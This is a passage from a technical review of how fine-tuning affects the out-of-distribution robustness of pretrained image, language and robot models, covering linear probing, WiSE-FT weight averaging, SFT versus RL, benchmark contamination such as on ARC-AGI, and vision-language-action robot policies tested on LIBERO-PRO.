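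For example, suppose the right answer is x₁ + x₂ and pretraining has found the perfect feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ with b₁ = b₂ = 1. All the training examples have x₂ = 0, but the OOD examples don't. Linear probing raises the head weight v to 1, and the model is right everywhere. Full fine-tuning from v = 0 raises v and b₁ together until their product is 1, at v ≈ 0.79 and b₁ ≈ 1.27. The model fits the training data perfectly, but b₂ is still 1, so it multiplies x₂ by 0.79 instead of 1. Stopping early doesn't help, because v never gets above 0.79.

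Kumar and colleagues prove that, with good enough pretrained features and OOD data that extend into directions the training data don't cover, the OOD error of full fine-tuning stays above zero throughout training. As the features approach perfection, linear probing's OOD error becomes negligible compared with that of full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning does better on ID data, because only it can correct flaws in the features. The theory assumes that one set of features works for both ID and OOD data, and they note that pretraining could supply such features if its data cover both kinds of input.

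To avoid this, they train the head first and then the whole network. In the example, the head would start the second stage at 1, so the error would be zero and the weights would not change. They tested the three methods on ten distribution shifts, using a CLIP model for ImageNet and ResNet-50s with various kinds of pretraining for the rest.

| Method | Average ID accuracy | Average OOD accuracy |
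|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The last two rows improve on the first by far more in OOD accuracy than in ID accuracy, so the gains are mostly effective robustness. Most of linear probing's lead over full fine-tuning comes from three of the ten shifts, DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, where it was ahead by 18 to 24 points. Full fine-tuning did better on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which closely imitate the original test sets. This pattern fits the theory, which concerns large shifts.

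The evidence for the mechanism is weaker. On one animal dataset, full fine-tuning moved the features of ID images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of OOD images by 0.0167. ID features moved more, as predicted, but the difference is small. Training the head before fine-tuning the full model reduced both distances to about 0.001.

Linear probing isn't always more robust than full fine-tuning. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared seven fine-tuning methods on DomainNet and found that linear probing had the lowest OOD robustness (61%) and full fine-tuning the highest (73%). The quality of the pretrained features may explain why this conflicts with Kumar and colleagues' results. They found that full fine-tuning could do better when they used an older pretraining method.

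### Averaging the weights

CLIP's text encoder supplies a classifier, so fine-tuning doesn't have to start from a random head. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) started full fine-tuning from that classifier in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, and the model still lost robustness, so a badly initialised head can't be the only cause of the loss.

Their method, WiSE-FT, fine-tunes the model as usual and then averages each weight with its value before fine-tuning:

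θ = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁,

where θ₀ are the zero-shot weights, θ₁ are the fine-tuned weights, and α is between 0 and 1. An α of 0 gives the zero-shot model, and an α of 1 gives the fine-tuned one. Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5 when nothing is known about the shift. The result is a single network, so it costs no more to run.

The table shows their results for the largest CLIP model. The last column is an estimate of effective robustness that isn't from the paper. It is based on the ImageNetV2 line that Andreassen and colleagues published, which has a slope of 0.9225 and an intercept of −0.4896 on the logit scale.

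| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Average of the five shifted sets | Effective robustness on V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 70.5 | 73.4 | 5.8 |
| Fine-tuned, classifier only | 85.2 | 75.8 | 72.6 | 0.3 |
| Fine-tuned, all layers | 86.2 | 76.8 | 68.6 | −0.1 |
| WiSE-FT, all layers, α = 0.5 | 86.8 | 79.5 | 76.9 | 1.8 |

Ordinary fine-tuning removed the whole gain on ImageNetV2. It also cut accuracy by 9 points on ImageNet-R and 12 on ImageNet-A. WiSE-FT had the highest accuracy on both ImageNet and the shifted sets, so it is the best choice of these four models. However, it kept only part of CLIP's lead over the baseline, which on ImageNetV2 fell from 0.27 to 0.11 on the logit scale. All these estimates use ImageNet as the only in-distribution test, because the two-test measure of Shi and colleagues requires knowing CLIP's training data, which is private.

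WiSE-FT also beat ordinary fine-tuning by 1.7 to 23.2 points on six other shifts, and never lowered ID accuracy by more than 0.3 points. The smallest gains were on the two re-collected CIFAR-10 sets, and the largest was on a set of video frames.

Wortsman and colleagues found that accuracy stays high along the straight line between the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights. This is surprising, because averaging two networks trained from different random weights usually gives a network no better than chance. The averaging probably works here because the fine-tuned model started from the zero-shot one. When fine-tuning changes only the classifier, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' scores. The two models make different mistakes, and the zero-shot model tends to be more confident on shifted images, so the average often agrees with it there. For example, if the zero-shot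 model gives "dog" 3 and "cat" 1, and the fine-tuned model gives them 1.5 and 2, the average favours "dog" by 2.25 to 1.5.

In these experiments, two ordinary fine-tuning runs that differed only in learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, ended within 0.3 points of each other on ImageNet but as much as 8 points apart under shift. A developer who checks only ID accuracy therefore can't tell which run produced the more robust model.

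*Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) reports that fine-tuning methods that keep CLIP's weights, features or output scores near their original values don't improve OOD robustness for every network design. It proposes keeping the model's predictions stable on simulated OOD images instead.

### What kind of pretraining survives fine-tuning?

Ramanujan and colleagues changed the pretraining data instead of the fine-tuning method. In their tests on wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, the number of pretraining images mattered most, and variety within each category made no difference.

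The detail of the labels had a smaller effect. Merging ImageNet's 1,000 categories into 232 broader ones lowered effective robustness slightly, and merging them further to 37 made no difference. It dropped again at 17, but even networks pretrained with five categories were much more robust than networks trained from scratch.

Pretraining on synthetic images also improved robustness. Computer-generated fractal patterns helped, though less than the same number of photographs. Networks pretrained on 150,000 images from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, were as robust as those pretrained on 150,000 photographs, but with a million images they were slightly less robust than with a million photographs.

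After fine-tuning, CLIP models fell on the same trend line as networks pretrained on ImageNet. Broad web pretraining gave them no extra effective robustness, even though OpenAI's models were pretrained on 400 million images. On this task, more data seems to stop helping by about a million images.

The loss that Andreassen and colleagues found didn't occur on the camera photographs. Ramanujan and colleagues compared their networks with the trend line for pretrained models after each pass through the data, and the networks showed no tendency to fall below it. It is unclear why the camera photographs behave differently from ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Pretraining also doesn't help with every shift of this type. On a set of satellite photographs, networks with and without pretraining ended up on the same line.

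### Fine-tuning newer models

Developers adapt language and vision-language models mainly in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), it produces its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on Meta's open model Llama-3.2-Vision-11B. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the OOD test. In a navigation task, training used compass directions and the OOD test used "left" and "right". The prompt stated the rule each time.

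| OOD task | Before | After RL | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

Supervised fine-tuning on a single rule probably taught the model to ignore the part of the prompt that states the rule, since the rule never changed. RL on the same single rule did not cause this damage. These results are raw accuracies under artificially changed instructions, without a baseline trend, so they don't measure effective robustness. But a fall from 80.8% to 1.3% is too large to be a side effect of lower general ability.

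*What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) found a similar contrast with geometry diagrams. Supervised fine-tuning on images and text sharply reduced performance on redrawn diagrams but not on familiar ones, while RL made the model's answers more consistent across versions of the same diagram. Supervised fine-tuning can also hurt language models that grade other models' answers. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) recommends using these models zero-shot when the only training data come from another domain.

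Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, offer an explanation based on how far training moves a model's answers. They measure this with the KL divergence between the original model π₀ and the fine-tuned model π on prompts from the new task:

KL = Σ π₀(y) · ln( π₀(y) / π(y) ),

where the sum runs over the possible answers y. Suppose two answers are equally correct and the original model gives each 50% of the time. Rewarding correctness leaves the model where it is, with a KL of 0. Training on examples that always use the first answer might push it to 99%, for a KL of about 1.6, without making the model any more correct.

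In one set of experiments with a small language model, Qwen 2.5 3B, and one robot policy, RL and supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on the new task, but supervised fine-tuning lowered scores on older tasks much more. KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy digit task and 71% in the language models. In the toy task, supervised training on the correct labels closest to the original model's answers caused even less forgetting than RL. The choice of training answers therefore seems to matter more than the choice of method. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT? (2026)* similarly tries to improve supervised fine-tuning by filtering its data.

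Shenfeld and colleagues measured forgetting of other tasks, which may not track effective robustness. In the ResNet-18 experiment by Andreassen and colleagues, preventing most of the forgetting didn't preserve any effective robustness. The evidence for WiSE-FT in language models has a similar gap. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applied it to Google's small Gemma-2-2B model and got better results on maths problems and a better starting point for RL, but these were ordinary test scores, not comparisons under shift.

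Fine-tuning can also help under shift. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks (2026)* tested code-writing models on altered prompts. Models without fine-tuning did worst, models with ordinary fine-tuning did better, and models fine-tuned on altered prompts did best. The models with ordinary fine-tuning also beat the original models on unaltered prompts, which may fully explain their lead on altered ones.

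RL doesn't guarantee robustness. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave open RL-trained vision-language models misleading captions or incorrect reasoning steps, and the models' accuracy dropped substantially. Closed commercial models made the same kinds of mistake but were much more robust. Zhao and colleagues attribute this gap to current open RL methods, although closed models may differ in many other ways. Adding misleading examples to the training improved robustness, but the models' written reasoning still became less consistent with their answers. Rewarding consistency between the two corrected this, but combining that reward with the misleading examples risked making the models rely on shortcuts.

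## Do language models show the same pattern?

Language models show part of the pattern. Early pretrained models often lost less accuracy than the models before them when the source of the text changed, and fine-tuning reduced their effective robustness much as it does in CLIP. Current models are much harder to assess because their training data may contain almost any public text, including the tests.

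### Early pretrained models

*Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu et al., 2020) compared thirteen models on seven datasets, training each model on one kind of text and testing it on another. The older models used word vectors, which represent each word as a list of numbers. The newer ones, such as BERT and RoBERTa, were transformers already pretrained on general text, which Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned on each task.

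In one task, the model decides whether a film review is positive or negative. The IMDb dataset contains long reviews by ordinary viewers, and SST-2 contains short ones by critics. The table shows accuracy on both datasets after training on each one.

| Model | Trained on IMDb: IMDb / SST-2 | Trained on SST-2: SST-2 / IMDb |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, word vectors | 91.0 / 83.0 | 85.3 / 81.0 |
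| Recurrent network, word vectors | 91.3 / 79.9 | 87.4 / 82.1 |
| BERT Base | 91.8 / 87.6 | 91.9 / 87.5 |
| RoBERTa | 94.3 / 91.0 | 95.6 / 92.8 |

Because the first three models have nearly the same accuracy on IMDb, BERT's lead of 5 to 8 points on SST-2 is close to a measurement of effective robustness. When the models train on SST-2 instead, BERT starts from a higher accuracy but loses about as many points as the convolutional network, so the table shows no sign of a gain in effective robustness in that direction.

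The differences were larger when models rated how similar two sentences are in meaning. For a recurrent network trained on image captions, the correlation with the correct ratings fell from 75.7 on image captions to 38.3 on video captions, while RoBERTa's stayed at about 94. However, RoBERTa started 18 points higher, so we can't tell how much of its advantage on video captions is effective robustness.

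Hendrycks and colleagues found that larger versions of BERT didn't have smaller gaps. RoBERTa was more robust than BERT Large, and they point to its larger pretraining set as one of the main differences between the two. But the amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because models using word vectors trained on about 840 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) were less robust than BERT, which was trained on roughly 3 billion.

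They also tested whether a model's confidence drops on text unlike anything in its task. They gave the film-review classifiers other kinds of text, such as newsgroup posts, and set each model's confidence threshold to flag 95% of it. At that setting, the recurrent network in the table wrongly flagged 85% of ordinary reviews, RoBERTa 43% and BERT Large 31%. RoBERTa was more accurate than BERT Large under shift but worse at distinguishing unfamiliar text from ordinary reviews.

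Pretraining didn't help with every distribution shift. Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, compared ten models and found that pretrained transformers were less robust than older models on noisy data. CLIP had a similar weakness on noisy digits.

### Zero-shot use, prompting and fine-tuning

*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) directly measured the effective robustness of more than 350 models, with 11 million to 175 billion parameters, at answering questions about a passage of text. The ID test was SQuAD, which has questions about Wikipedia articles. The 15 OOD tests used other sources, such as news stories, Reddit posts, Amazon reviews and medical articles.

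The score was F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the model's words that belong to the correct answer, and R is the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave. If the answer is "1969" and the model writes "in 1969", P is 0.5, R is 1 and F1 is 67%.

The baseline came from models fine-tuned on all of SQuAD with a new output layer that predicts where the answer starts and ends in the passage. As with images, their scores fell along a line on logit axes, and network design and size had little effect on robustness.

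| Method | Effective robustness |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning with a new output layer | About zero, by definition |
| Fine-tuning only a small share of the weights | No clear gain over fine-tuning all of them |
| Fine-tuning methods designed for robustness | About zero |
| Fine-tuning the existing network to write out the answer, on 16 to 1,024 examples | Positive |
| One or four solved examples in the prompt, no training | Clearly positive |
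| Zero-shot | Clearly positive |

The effective robustness of two GPT models with more than a billion parameters declined as the number of fine-tuning examples rose from 16 to 1,024. Andreassen and colleagues saw a similar decline in the later stages of fine-tuning image models.

Higher effective robustness didn't mean better answers. The best fully fine-tuned model did about as well on the out-of-distribution tests as the best model with examples in its prompt, and it scored more than 10 points higher on SQuAD. Zero-shot and prompted models also weren't more robust on every test. On SearchQA, a set of quiz-show questions, they had no extra robustness, except for two large models, GPT-J and OPT-175B.

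This resembles the CLIP results, but CLIP was compared with networks trained on ImageNet from scratch, whereas every model that Awadalla and colleagues tested was pretrained. Their comparison therefore shows how much robustness models lose in fine-tuning, but not how much pretraining adds.

Shi and colleagues' objection to using a single in-distribution test also applies to language models. Fine-tuning on SQuAD teaches a model that dataset's conventions, such as how long an answer should be. This probably helps more on SQuAD than on other datasets, so zero-shot models may look more robust than they are.

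### Harder test sets

Some of the shifts in early language studies were small. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, measured how similar popular datasets are by averaging the embeddings of their texts and comparing the averages. IMDb and SST, the source of SST-2, had a similarity of 0.85, one of the highest of any pair, although researchers often treat one as OOD for the other. Amazon reviews and tweets had a similarity of 0.25. A T5-large model trained on Amazon reviews got 90.9% on Amazon and 92.7% on IMDb, so it lost nothing under the supposed shift. (IMDb has no neutral reviews, which makes it easier.)

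The team then built BOSS, a benchmark with five tasks and 20 datasets. Each task has one large, varied ID set and three OOD sets from different sources. Among the datasets that met these conditions, the team preferred those on which a model trained on the ID set lost the most accuracy. The table shows results on the sentiment task, with the two OpenAI models tested zero-shot.

| Model | Amazon (ID) | DynaSent (sentences chosen to fool models) | SemEval (tweets) | SST |
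|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large, fine-tuned on Amazon | 90.9 | 47.4 | 49.9 | 75.2 |
| text-davinci-003 | 82.9 | 70.1 | 66.9 | 77.1 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 85.6 | 74.5 | 68.3 | 77.0 |

The OpenAI models look much more robust, but the comparison favors them. The team picked these OOD sets partly because T5-large did badly on them, just as ImageNet-A consists of images that ResNet-50 misclassified. The advantage was less consistent on the other tasks. Across all five tasks, gpt-3.5-turbo scored below the fine-tuned models on every ID set but above them on 8 of the 15 OOD sets. It scored below them on all three OOD sets for finding names in text.

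Yuan and colleagues also looked for a baseline trend by fine-tuning models of different sizes on different amounts of data. On most tasks, OOD scores rose with ID scores along a line. For question answering, OOD scores rose slowly up to a certain ID score and then quickly. For judging whether one sentence follows from another, the trend was V-shaped on some pairs of ID and OOD datasets, with OOD accuracy falling before it rose. A single straight line can't serve as the baseline in these cases.

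Comparing raw scores can be misleading, as one toxicity test shows. The ID set, Civil Comments, contains public online comments, and the OOD set, AdvCivil, contains comments that an algorithm altered to fool classifiers. T0-3B, a small instruction-following model, scored 10.6% on the ordinary comments and 80.9% on the altered ones, where it did slightly better than gpt-3.5-turbo. It probably called nearly everything toxic, which is usually wrong on Civil Comments and usually right on AdvCivil.

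*Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (its 2023 paper) reached a similar verdict on the standard benchmarks.

The researchers argue that more work with several popular data splits is unlikely to teach us much about OOD robustness. They found that contrast sets still expose major weaknesses. A contrast set contains test questions with small edits that change the right answer, such as replacing "worth every minute" with "not worth a minute" in a film review.

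### Why the measure is hard to apply

The ID test, the baseline and the OOD test are all problematic for current language models. Developers rarely disclose the training text, which is so vast and varied that no single dataset can represent it as an ID test. There are also no ordinary models of comparable ability to use as a baseline, since every capable language model starts with broad pretraining.

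The biggest problem is knowing which test data are out-of-distribution (OOD) for a language model. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which of their datasets are OOD for large language models, and that contamination may have inflated the scores. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) explicitly assumes that its two OOD benchmarks are OOD for the models it tests. For CLIP-style models, researchers could search LAION for copies of the test images and remove drawings from it, but outsiders can't search or filter a private text collection.

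Contamination can raise or lower a model's apparent effective robustness without changing its ability. In the made-up baseline from the first section, an ordinary model with 75% ID accuracy has 62.2% OOD accuracy. If such a model has memorised the answers to a random 20% of the OOD questions, its OOD accuracy rises to 20% + 0.8 × 62.2% = 69.8%, so it appears to have 7.6 points of effective robustness. If it has memorised the answers to a random 20% of the ID questions instead, its ID accuracy rises to 80%, and the baseline predicts 68.7% OOD accuracy. Its actual OOD accuracy is still 62.2%, so it appears to have an effective robustness of −6.5 points.

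### Altered and newly written questions

One way around contamination is to reword familiar questions. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) paraphrased questions from standard benchmarks and found that scores dropped significantly, but the ranking of the models stayed fairly stable. This resembles the ImageNetV2 result, where every model lost accuracy and the order hardly changed.

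A drop on paraphrased questions doesn't prove that a model memorised the originals. The model may be sensitive to wording for other reasons, or some paraphrases may be less clear. The test can also miss contamination, because a model that has seen a question and its answer may still recognise the reworded version. Contrast sets are stricter because they change the question so that the memorised answer is wrong. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* uses a similar test, changing the values of the face cards in a card game.

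Another option is to use questions written after the model's training data were collected. Yuan and colleagues consider this change over time the only confirmed distribution shift for large language models. Using newer questions ensures that the training data contain no copies of them, but the data may still contain questions of the same type. A new exam in a familiar format may be no more OOD for a language model than a new sketch was for CLIP. Each test also becomes outdated, because the next model's training data may include it.

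Private test sets stay useful for longer, but they have the same weakness if developers can practise on similar material. ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, shows how this can happen. In the first two versions, a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The foundation keeps the official test puzzles private.

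In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation says it believes recent models have nonetheless learned these two versions in training, whether or not their developers intended it. Developers can ask a model to invent similar puzzles, check its solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. Repeating this for millions of puzzles could cover most of the kinds of puzzle in the private set, which would be domain contamination.

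The foundation's evidence is a piece of reasoning by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the puzzles as grids of numbers, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. The model still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC-AGI's colour code. This is good evidence that ARC-AGI material was in the training data, but weaker evidence of large-scale practice, since the model could have learned the code from the public puzzles.

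*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think scores 96.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, while Claude Opus 4.6 scores 93.0% and 68.8%. These drops alone don't measure robustness, because the second version is also harder for people, who take about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 30 on the first. The survey also says that most of the leaderboard gains may come from training on huge numbers of synthetic puzzles.

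### ARC-AGI-3

The foundation released the third version in March 2026 and designed it to be new to the systems that take it. Each environment is a small turn-based game on a 64-by-64 grid, with no instructions or stated goal, so the player has to work out the rules and the aim by acting. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the designers tried to avoid any resemblance to existing games. Only 25 environments are public. The foundation deliberately gave the 110 private ones different mechanics, so practising on the public ones should help less.

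Ten members of the public tried each environment, and the foundation kept only those that at least two people finished on first contact. It then compares the number of actions an AI system takes on a level, a, with a human baseline, h:

level score = (h / a)².

If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions, a system that needs 100 scores 1% on that level. Later levels count for more, and the foundation caps the credit for beating the human baseline.

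At release, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 0.50%, on the semi-private set, which the foundation uses to test commercial models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. These scores are for models available in March 2026.

Even a high score on ARC-AGI-3 wouldn't show what broad pretraining achieves on its own. Developers also train these models by reinforcement learning, often on tasks where software can check the answer, and the models reason at length before each move. The foundation credits the breakthrough on ARC-AGI-1 to this kind of reasoning. It says that base models, which have only been pretrained, still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, years after the puzzles became public. But it also says that reasoning models do well only in domains their base model knows enough about, so pretraining may be necessary but not sufficient.

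The harness, the software that connects a model to the game, can also affect scores, but its benefit can carry over unevenly to other environments. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public environments and then tested these on the others. With the added harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one environment but stayed at 0.0% on another.

Developers may also have trained their models on similar games since March. The foundation tries to report only systems not specially prepared for the benchmark, but it can't inspect commercial models' training data. ARC-AGI-3 has no matching ID test, so even without such preparation, a score would measure how well a system handles new games, not whether it handles them better than its general ability would predict. Testing the same model before and after reinforcement learning, with the same harness,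 would at least show how much of the score pretraining accounts for.

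## How well do robot policies built on pretrained models handle new conditions?

A robot policy is a model that chooses a robot's movements from camera images and an instruction. Policies built on models pretrained on web data handle new objects, instructions and rooms better than earlier policies, but slightly moving an object or a camera can still make them fail. Most of the evidence concerns vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are pretrained vision-language models trained further on robot demonstrations.

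### How a VLA is made

Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind set out the basic method in *RT-2*. They started from two models that answer questions about pictures, PaLI-X and PaLM-E. Their robot data came from 13 robots over 17 months in an office kitchen, and each demonstration had a written instruction made up of a verb such as "pick" or "open" and the name of an object.

A vision-language model outputs text, so the team turned movements into text. Three numbers describe how far the robot's hand should move, three describe how it should rotate, and one sets how far the gripper opens. The team rounded each number to one of 256 levels and added a command for ending the task. For example, if the hand could move up to 10 centimetres either way along an axis, each level would cover about 0.8 millimetres. A training example then looks like any other question about a picture,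 except that it asks what action the robot should take to carry out the instruction, and the answer is a string of whole numbers.

Brohan and colleagues kept some of the original web data in the training mixture so the model would not forget what it had learned from them. Robot data made up about half of the mixture for PaLI-X and two thirds for PaLM-E.

Later VLAs often produce movements differently. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 first writes a short subtask such as "pick up the plate". A smaller, specialised part of the network then outputs a sequence of continuous movements, sent to the robot at 50 commands per second.

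### Why errors build up

When an image classifier mislabels one picture, the next picture stays the same. A policy's mistakes change what it sees next. In the notation of Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, the policy π picks an action a from the current observation o and the instruction l, and the world moves to a new state s that depends on that action:

a_t ~ π( · | o_t, l ),  s_{t+1} ~ P( · | s_t, a_t ).

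If the gripper stops two centimetres short of a cup, the next image may show a position that appears in no demonstration. An episode that began in distribution can therefore move out of it, making further mistakes more likely.

A small drop in a policy's per-step accuracy can greatly reduce its success on a long task. In a hypothetical task of 100 steps where any mistake causes failure, a policy that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes 90% of episodes. If a distribution shift lowers per-step accuracy to 99%, the policy completes only 37%.

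Robot policies can recover from many mistakes. Ten minutes of cleaning at 50 commands per second takes 30,000 commands, and a policy would almost never succeed if every error caused the task to fail. A robot's success rate therefore depends on both how often the policy errs and how often it recovers, so a 30-point drop in success rate is not comparable to a 30-point drop in image accuracy.

### RT-2 on new objects, backgrounds and places

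Brohan and colleagues ran about 6,000 trials on real robots, covering more than 200 tasks with instructions from the training data and more than 280 with new objects, backgrounds or environments. The table gives success rates in percent. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for easier cases and the second for harder ones, such as an office desk in place of a kitchen sink.

| Policy | Seen tasks | New objects | New backgrounds | New environments | Average on new conditions |
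|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R3M | 45 | 32 / 14 | 13 / 9 | 0 / 2 | 12 |
| VC-1 | 63 | 34 / 10 | 13 / 3 | 0 / 0 | 10 |
| MOO | 75 | 58 / 48 | 38 / 41 | 19 / 3 | 35 |
| RT-1 | 92 | 31 / 43 | 71 / 9 | 26 / 14 | 32 |
| RT-2 (PaLI-X) | 91 | 70 / 62 | 96 / 48 | 63 / 35 | 62 |
| RT-2 (PaLM-E) | 93 | 84 / 76 | 75 / 71 | 36 / 33 | 62 |

RT-1 is an earlier Google policy that doesn't start from a vision-language model. It learned from the same robot data as RT-2 and matches it on seen tasks, so RT-2's 30-point lead under new conditions is close to a measurement of effective robustness. Few robot comparisons come this close to controlling for in-distribution success. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, though, because RT-1 has 35 million parameters and the RT-2 models have 12 billion and 55 billion.

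To separate the effect of pretraining from that of size, Brohan and colleagues trained a 5-billion-parameter version from random weights. It averaged 9% success under new conditions, against 42% for the pretrained version trained on the same robot data. They did not test seen tasks in this experiment, so the version without pretraining may have done badly on those too.

Not every kind of pretraining helped. R3M and VC-1, which start from visual networks pretrained for robotics, did worse than RT-1 on both seen and new tasks.

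"New" here means absent from the robot data. The web data surely contained Pepsi cans and office desks, much as LAION contained drawings. PaLM-E's pretraining data also included robot images that can resemble the test scenes, but not the movements the tests required. Brohan and colleagues report this overlap only for PaLM-E, and the version built on PaLI-X did equally well on average.

RT-2 could also follow instructions that needed knowledge from the web, such as "move apple to 3" or "move coke can to person with glasses". On a set of such instructions, the two RT-2 models succeeded 60% and 40% of the time, compared with 17% for RT-1.

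But the pretrained models gained no new physical skills. RT-2 did poorly at grasping objects by the handle, wiping with a towel and folding. After learning to push blocks in another set-up, it moved to the correct object but let a pen roll off the table.

### π0.5 in new homes

In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) tested a VLA in homes that were not in its training data. The training data closest to this test were about 400 hours of wheeled, two-armed robots doing household tasks in about 100 homes, but they made up only 2.4% of the examples in the first stage of training. The rest came from other robots, the web and descriptions of subtasks.

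The team then tested the robots in three real homes that were not in the training data, where they had to put items in a drawer, laundry in a basket and dishes in the sink. The team ran ten trials per task and scored the share of steps the robot completed. Black and colleagues report consistent success on tasks lasting two to five minutes, and the model could also clean a whole kitchen or bedroom in 10 to 15 minutes.

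The best evidence comes from a comparison in mock homes between a model trained on data from 104 other locations and a control model that was also trained on data from the test homes. The two did about equally well, so testing in new homes lowered the policy's performance little or not at all, at least for these tasks.

The tasks were familiar, since the training data contained similar cleaning and tidying. Unfamiliar drawer handles were a persistent problem, and the robot sometimes opened and closed a drawer repeatedly while putting things away. As the number of training locations grew, success with kinds of objects absent from the robot data improved more slowly than success with familiar kinds.

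### Small changes to a standard benchmark

LIBERO is a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm handles objects on a table, and most VLA developers report results on it. Its test tasks are the same as its training tasks except for shifts too small to see in the objects' starting positions, so a high score is an ID result.

Zhou and colleagues tested three VLAs, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, on versions of the LIBERO tasks with larger changes. All three succeed more than 90% of the time on standard LIBERO. When objects were moved, OpenVLA and π0 fell to 0% on the tasks that vary the goal, while π0.5 kept 38%. When an object was moved progressively farther, success dropped to zero beyond 0.2 simulator units for OpenVLA and π0, and beyond about 0.4 for π0.5.

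Some of the failures suggest that the policies were replaying familiar movements:

- With the salad dressing removed from the scene, the robot still closed its gripper where the bottle usually stands.
- With a can of soup in the bottle's place, it picked up the soup.
- With the instruction replaced by "xxx", it fetched the salad dressing as usual.
- It could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but failed when one instruction asked for both.

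The "xxx" result makes the models' tolerance of new wording hard to interpret, because a policy that ignores its instructions will pass any test that only rewords them. Zhou and colleagues make the same point and attribute the apparent stability to overfitting.

Performance "collapses to 0.0%", as the abstract puts it, only in the worst cases; the models tolerated some changes of colour, texture and wording. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, also cautions that these failures don't by themselves prove memorisation.

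Later work has adopted the LIBERO-PRO tests. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) runs 200 episodes for each combination of task group and kind of change, enough to estimate a success rate to within about 7 percentage points. It reports each kind of change separately, which is useful because an average can hide that a policy handles new colours but not new positions.

### Picking the right object

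A policy that picks up the wrong object may have misread the instruction or aimed badly. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders, 2026) uses a simulated test to distinguish these two errors. The policy is instructed to grasp one of five objects on a table. "Success" means holding the named object at the end, "any grasp" means picking up any object at some point, and "reach" means ending within 5 centimetres of the named object.

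The team fine-tuned the pretrained π0.5 and SmolVLA (a small VLA) at several levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, each object stays within its own 4 by 6 centimetre region, similar to LIBERO. The regions grow with difficulty until, at the hardest level, any object can be anywhere on the table. Each row of the results table is based on 100 episodes.

| Policy | Object placement | Success | Any grasp | Reach |
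|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 4 × 6 cm regions | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| SmolVLA | 8 × 12 cm regions | 37% | 48% | 93% |
| SmolVLA | 12 × 16 cm regions | 41% | 50% | 100% |
| SmolVLA | Anywhere | 2% | 12% | 4% |
| π0.5 | 12 × 16 cm regions | 10% | 11% | 60% |
| π0.5 | Anywhere | 6% | 15% | 16% |

The team retrained the policies for each level, so distribution shift didn't cause these drops. They occurred because the policies learned the task badly once location no longer indicated the right object. With free placement, SmolVLA held the right object in about one in six of the episodes where it grasped anything, roughly what choosing at random among five objects would give. Training it on 100,000 demonstrations instead of 10,000 didn't help.

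A separate experiment did test a shift. SmolVLA trained with each object in three of the five regions and was tested with the object in the other two. Training covered every object and every region, but not these pairings.

| Pairing of object and region | Success | Any grasp | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 44% | 57% | 100% |
| New | 0% | 31% | 2% |

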